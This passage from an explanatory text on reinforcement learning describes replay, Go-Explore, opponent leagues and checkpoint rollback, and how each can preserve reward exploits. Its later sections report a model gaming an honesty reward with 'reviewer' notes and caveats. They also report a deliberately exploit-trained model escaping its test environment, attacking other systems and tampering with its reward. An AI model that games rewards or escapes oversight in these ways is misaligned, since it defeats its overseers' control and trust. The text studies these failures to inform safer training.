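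Suppose a designer closes the loophole after the three-behaviour agent has come to use the exploit 99.97% of the time. Without replay, the agent would take about 64 batches to produce a single success through the intended behaviour, as calculated earlier. If every update instead replays a stored success, the intended behaviour returns to 50% after about 50 updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

Jiang and colleagues used replay to let GRPO learn from groups of answers that are all wrong or all right, from which it would otherwise learn nothing. Their program stores the model's answers to each problem. It adds earlier correct answers to the same problem when the whole group is wrong, and earlier failures when the whole group is right. One stored success among eight new failures would get a relative score of +2.83, and each failure would get −0.35, before the researchers apply a scaling factor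 to limit the influence of old answers.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 with the full method and 35.6% without replay. On OlympiadBench, the scores were 54.6% and 45.7%. The full method also shows the model its past failures on hard problems and gives partial rewards to answers that were cut off at the length limit. Removing either of these parts lowered the scores.

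The full method had mixed effects on coverage. It raised pass@16 from the starting model's 70.0% to 76.7% on AIME, a gain of two problems, and from 62.9% to 69.9% on OlympiadBench. It left pass@16 unchanged on Minerva and slightly lowered it on AMC, another competition. Shen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that replay prevents forgetting. Their puzzle-solving model did far better when it kept training on its own past successes.

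Replay can't help with a problem the model has never solved, because there is no success to store. Replaying old answers can also keep the model using a clumsy method after it has found a better one. Self-imitation reduces this risk by skipping stored attempts whose reward was no higher than the agent's current estimate, but this works only if the better method earns more reward.

### Returning to abandoned places

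Replay gives the agent old data, but exploring further from an old discovery requires getting back to it. A common way to encourage exploration is to reward novelty. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual form, a weighted sum of a bonus and the task's own reward:

$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{int}} + \beta\,r_{\text{ext}}$$

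The bonus, r_int, might be high for states the agent has rarely visited.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) identifies two ways this can fail. One is detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one, and then wanders into the east one. By the time it has finished there, the path back to the unexplored half of the west maze is no longer novel, and the agent's network may have forgotten the way.

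The other failure, derailment, happens when the agent still has a reason to return but keeps taking random exploratory actions along the way. If the route requires 200 exact steps and the agent makes a wrong move 1% of the time, it arrives in 13% of attempts. If it makes a wrong move 5% of the time, it arrives in about one of every 28,500 attempts.

Go-Explore avoids both failures by keeping an archive outside the network. It groups similar states into cells, at first by shrinking each frame of the game to an 11-by-8 greyscale image. It then repeats four steps:

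1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as cells it has rarely visited, but giving every cell some chance.
2. Return to the cell without exploring, by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the route to each. If a route to a known cell has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps, replace the old route.

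The result is a list of actions that works only in a simulator with no randomness. A second phase uses reinforcement learning to train a network that works despite randomness. Training starts the agent near the end of a successful route and moves the starting point back as the agent learns to match the route's score.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Fedus and colleagues' agent got stuck at 6,600 points, the final networks averaged 43,763. Earlier exploration methods had averaged at most about 11,500, and human experts averaged 34,900. When the researchers defined cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 666,474. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that used this kind of knowledge about the game and averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

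The 2021 paper also compares Go-Explore with a novelty bonus that used the same cells, on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore reliably found solutions for all four shelves, but the agent with the bonus never earned the task's reward, even with 50 times as much training. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. The researchers attribute this failure to derailment.

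Most of these results depend on a simulator that can return to a saved state, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do. An agent could learn to travel back to a cell, but this takes much more computation. In the 2019 experiments without game knowledge, training the final networks took about 4.35 billion frames, more than three times as many as the exploration.

The archive's usefulness depends on whether its cells separate situations that call for different actions. In the game *Pitfall*, many such situations look almost the same, so cells based on shrunken images group them together. Ecoffet and colleagues reported that the method found 22 rooms and no reward with these cells, but all 255 rooms with cells based on the character's position and room.

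Removing randomness can also make a bad solution look good. For example, an agent might find a way to cross a busy road on foot that works only because the cars always appear at the same moments. The archive would keep this route instead of a longer one over a bridge, and later training could not make it safe.

### Playing past opponents

When an agent learns a game by playing against itself, it can lose a skill that its current opponent no longer tests. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against its latest version, which always plays rock. The agent learns to play paper, the next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. The agent is then no harder to beat than when it started, even though each version beat the one before it.

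Training against stored opponents breaks the cycle. If each new version trains against the average play of all earlier ones, the collection of moves approaches an equal mix, which no opponent can beat on average. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game *StarCraft II* in 2019, used a large-scale version of this idea. Its agents played against a league of frozen earlier agents and met those they still lost to more often. The league also included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

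Suppose the program picks each opponent in proportion to the square of the agent's chance of losing to it. An opponent that beats the agent in half their games then appears 25 times as often as one that beats it in a tenth of them. As soon as the agent starts losing games because it has lost a skill, it gets more practice at that skill. The league needs a lot of computation for agents that serve only as opponents, and it can't protect a skill that none of its members test.

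### Going back to a checkpoint

A saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, preserves everything the agent could do at that point. The difficulty is knowing when to go back. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, automated the decision while training a nine-billion-parameter model to research questions using web searches and images. Their program goes back when entropy has fallen sharply while the outcome score has stopped changing:

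$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H, \qquad \left|\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}\right| \le \delta_a$$

Here H̄ and ā are moving averages of entropy and answer quality, u is the current update, w is the window length, and the δ's are thresholds. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the program restores the saved network and optimiser from before the collapse. It then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

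Tai and colleagues prefer this to a permanent bonus because the agent already explores a lot early in training, when extra randomness can stop it from using what it has just learned. In their main run, they went back to step 20 and trained for five more steps. Entropy recovered in the resumed run, which did better on a validation set than the original run. Generating the rollouts took about 25 minutes per step, or roughly two hours for the five steps.

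The evidence comes from one original run and one resumed run. Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so either could have caused the improvement. The limit on tool-use turns also matters in such comparisons, since the resumed model scored 42.3% with up to 75 turns but 35.7% with up to 50.

Developers also return to earlier checkpoints to remove behaviour they don't want. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding disclaimers and caveats to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before this behaviour appeared and changed the training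 environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

The second step, changing the reward, is essential. If a designer rolls the three-behaviour agent back from t = 40 to t = 5 and leaves the reward unchanged, the exploit grows from 5% back to 98% in another 35 units of training. If the designer also changes the reward so that the exploit earns nothing, it falls to about 0.1% within five units.

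### Keeping exploits along with the rest

Methods that preserve an agent's discoveries can also preserve unwanted ones, and Go-Explore is the clearest example. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a sequence of actions triggers a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 57 runs that completed the first level without special knowledge of the game, 51 had a best route that used this bug. The archive kept these routes, as designed, because they had the highest scores. Ecoffet and colleagues removed them before training the final networks, but to do so they had to know about the bug and be able to recognise it.

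A store of successful answers has the same weakness. In the early MACO-RL run described above, a buffer that kept every rewarded attempt at the feature-adding tasks would have been 42.8% exploits. Closing the loophole would not have removed them, because they would have kept their old scores until someone rescored them.

The rollback rule in *Long-MDR* can also respond to an exploit too late. Suppose it monitors the three-behaviour agent with a window of 10 units of t and thresholds of 0.2 for entropy and 0.02 for reward. It first detects a collapse at t = 40, when reward has levelled off because the agent uses the exploit in almost every attempt. Going back to t = 30 would restore an agent that already uses the exploit in 89% of its attempts.

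Exploration bonuses add a second objective that an agent can exploit. For instance, a bonus for unfamiliar images could keep an agent in front of a screen of random noise. Ecoffet and colleagues describe agents that jump often, or visit dead ends, to reach new states that contribute nothing to the score. The partial reward that Jiang and colleagues give to unfinished answers could have a similar weakness, because it favours answers that are very uncertain at a few points and confident elsewhere, whether or not the reasoning is good. They report better accuracy with this reward, so its benefits seem to have outweighed any such gaming in their experiments.

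Each method therefore needs some information about the designer's aim that the reward may not supply.

| Method | What it keeps | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus or looser clipping | Some probability on less common actions | How much variety is useful, and whether the alternatives are acceptable |
| KL penalty | Behaviour that was common in the reference model | That the reference model behaves acceptably, and how often the trained agent does the job |
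| Replay of successes | Attempts that scored well | Which of them were honest |
| Go-Explore | The best-scoring route to each cell | Which situations differ in important ways, and which routes use bugs |
| League of opponents | Skill against past opponents | Whether winning is really the aim, and whether the rules have loopholes |
| Return to a checkpoint | Everything in the old copy | When the unwanted behaviour began, and what in the reward caused it |

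Methods for other kinds of loss also need such information. Boundary gating relies on a checker to count a model's correct answers, and Mesh Learning needs a list of solution methods worth keeping. Weight clipping needs no information about the task, but it therefore can't distinguish a useful skill from an exploit.

Getting this information is difficult even for a large developer. In an April 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems including exploits, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

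To test the effects of such environments, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. It had not behaved this badly before that training. If learning exploits can change a model's behaviour on other tasks in this way, a method that preserves those exploits may do more harm than the original loophole.

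Keeping old behaviour outside the network makes such mistakes easier to correct. Ecoffet and colleagues could delete the routes that used the bug because the archive stored each one separately and no network had yet learned from them. A designer who discovers a loophole can also rescore stored rollouts if they contain enough detail to identify the exploit. Once the agent has learned the exploit, deleting the records is not enough, and the designer has to retrain the network or restore a copy saved before it learned the exploit.
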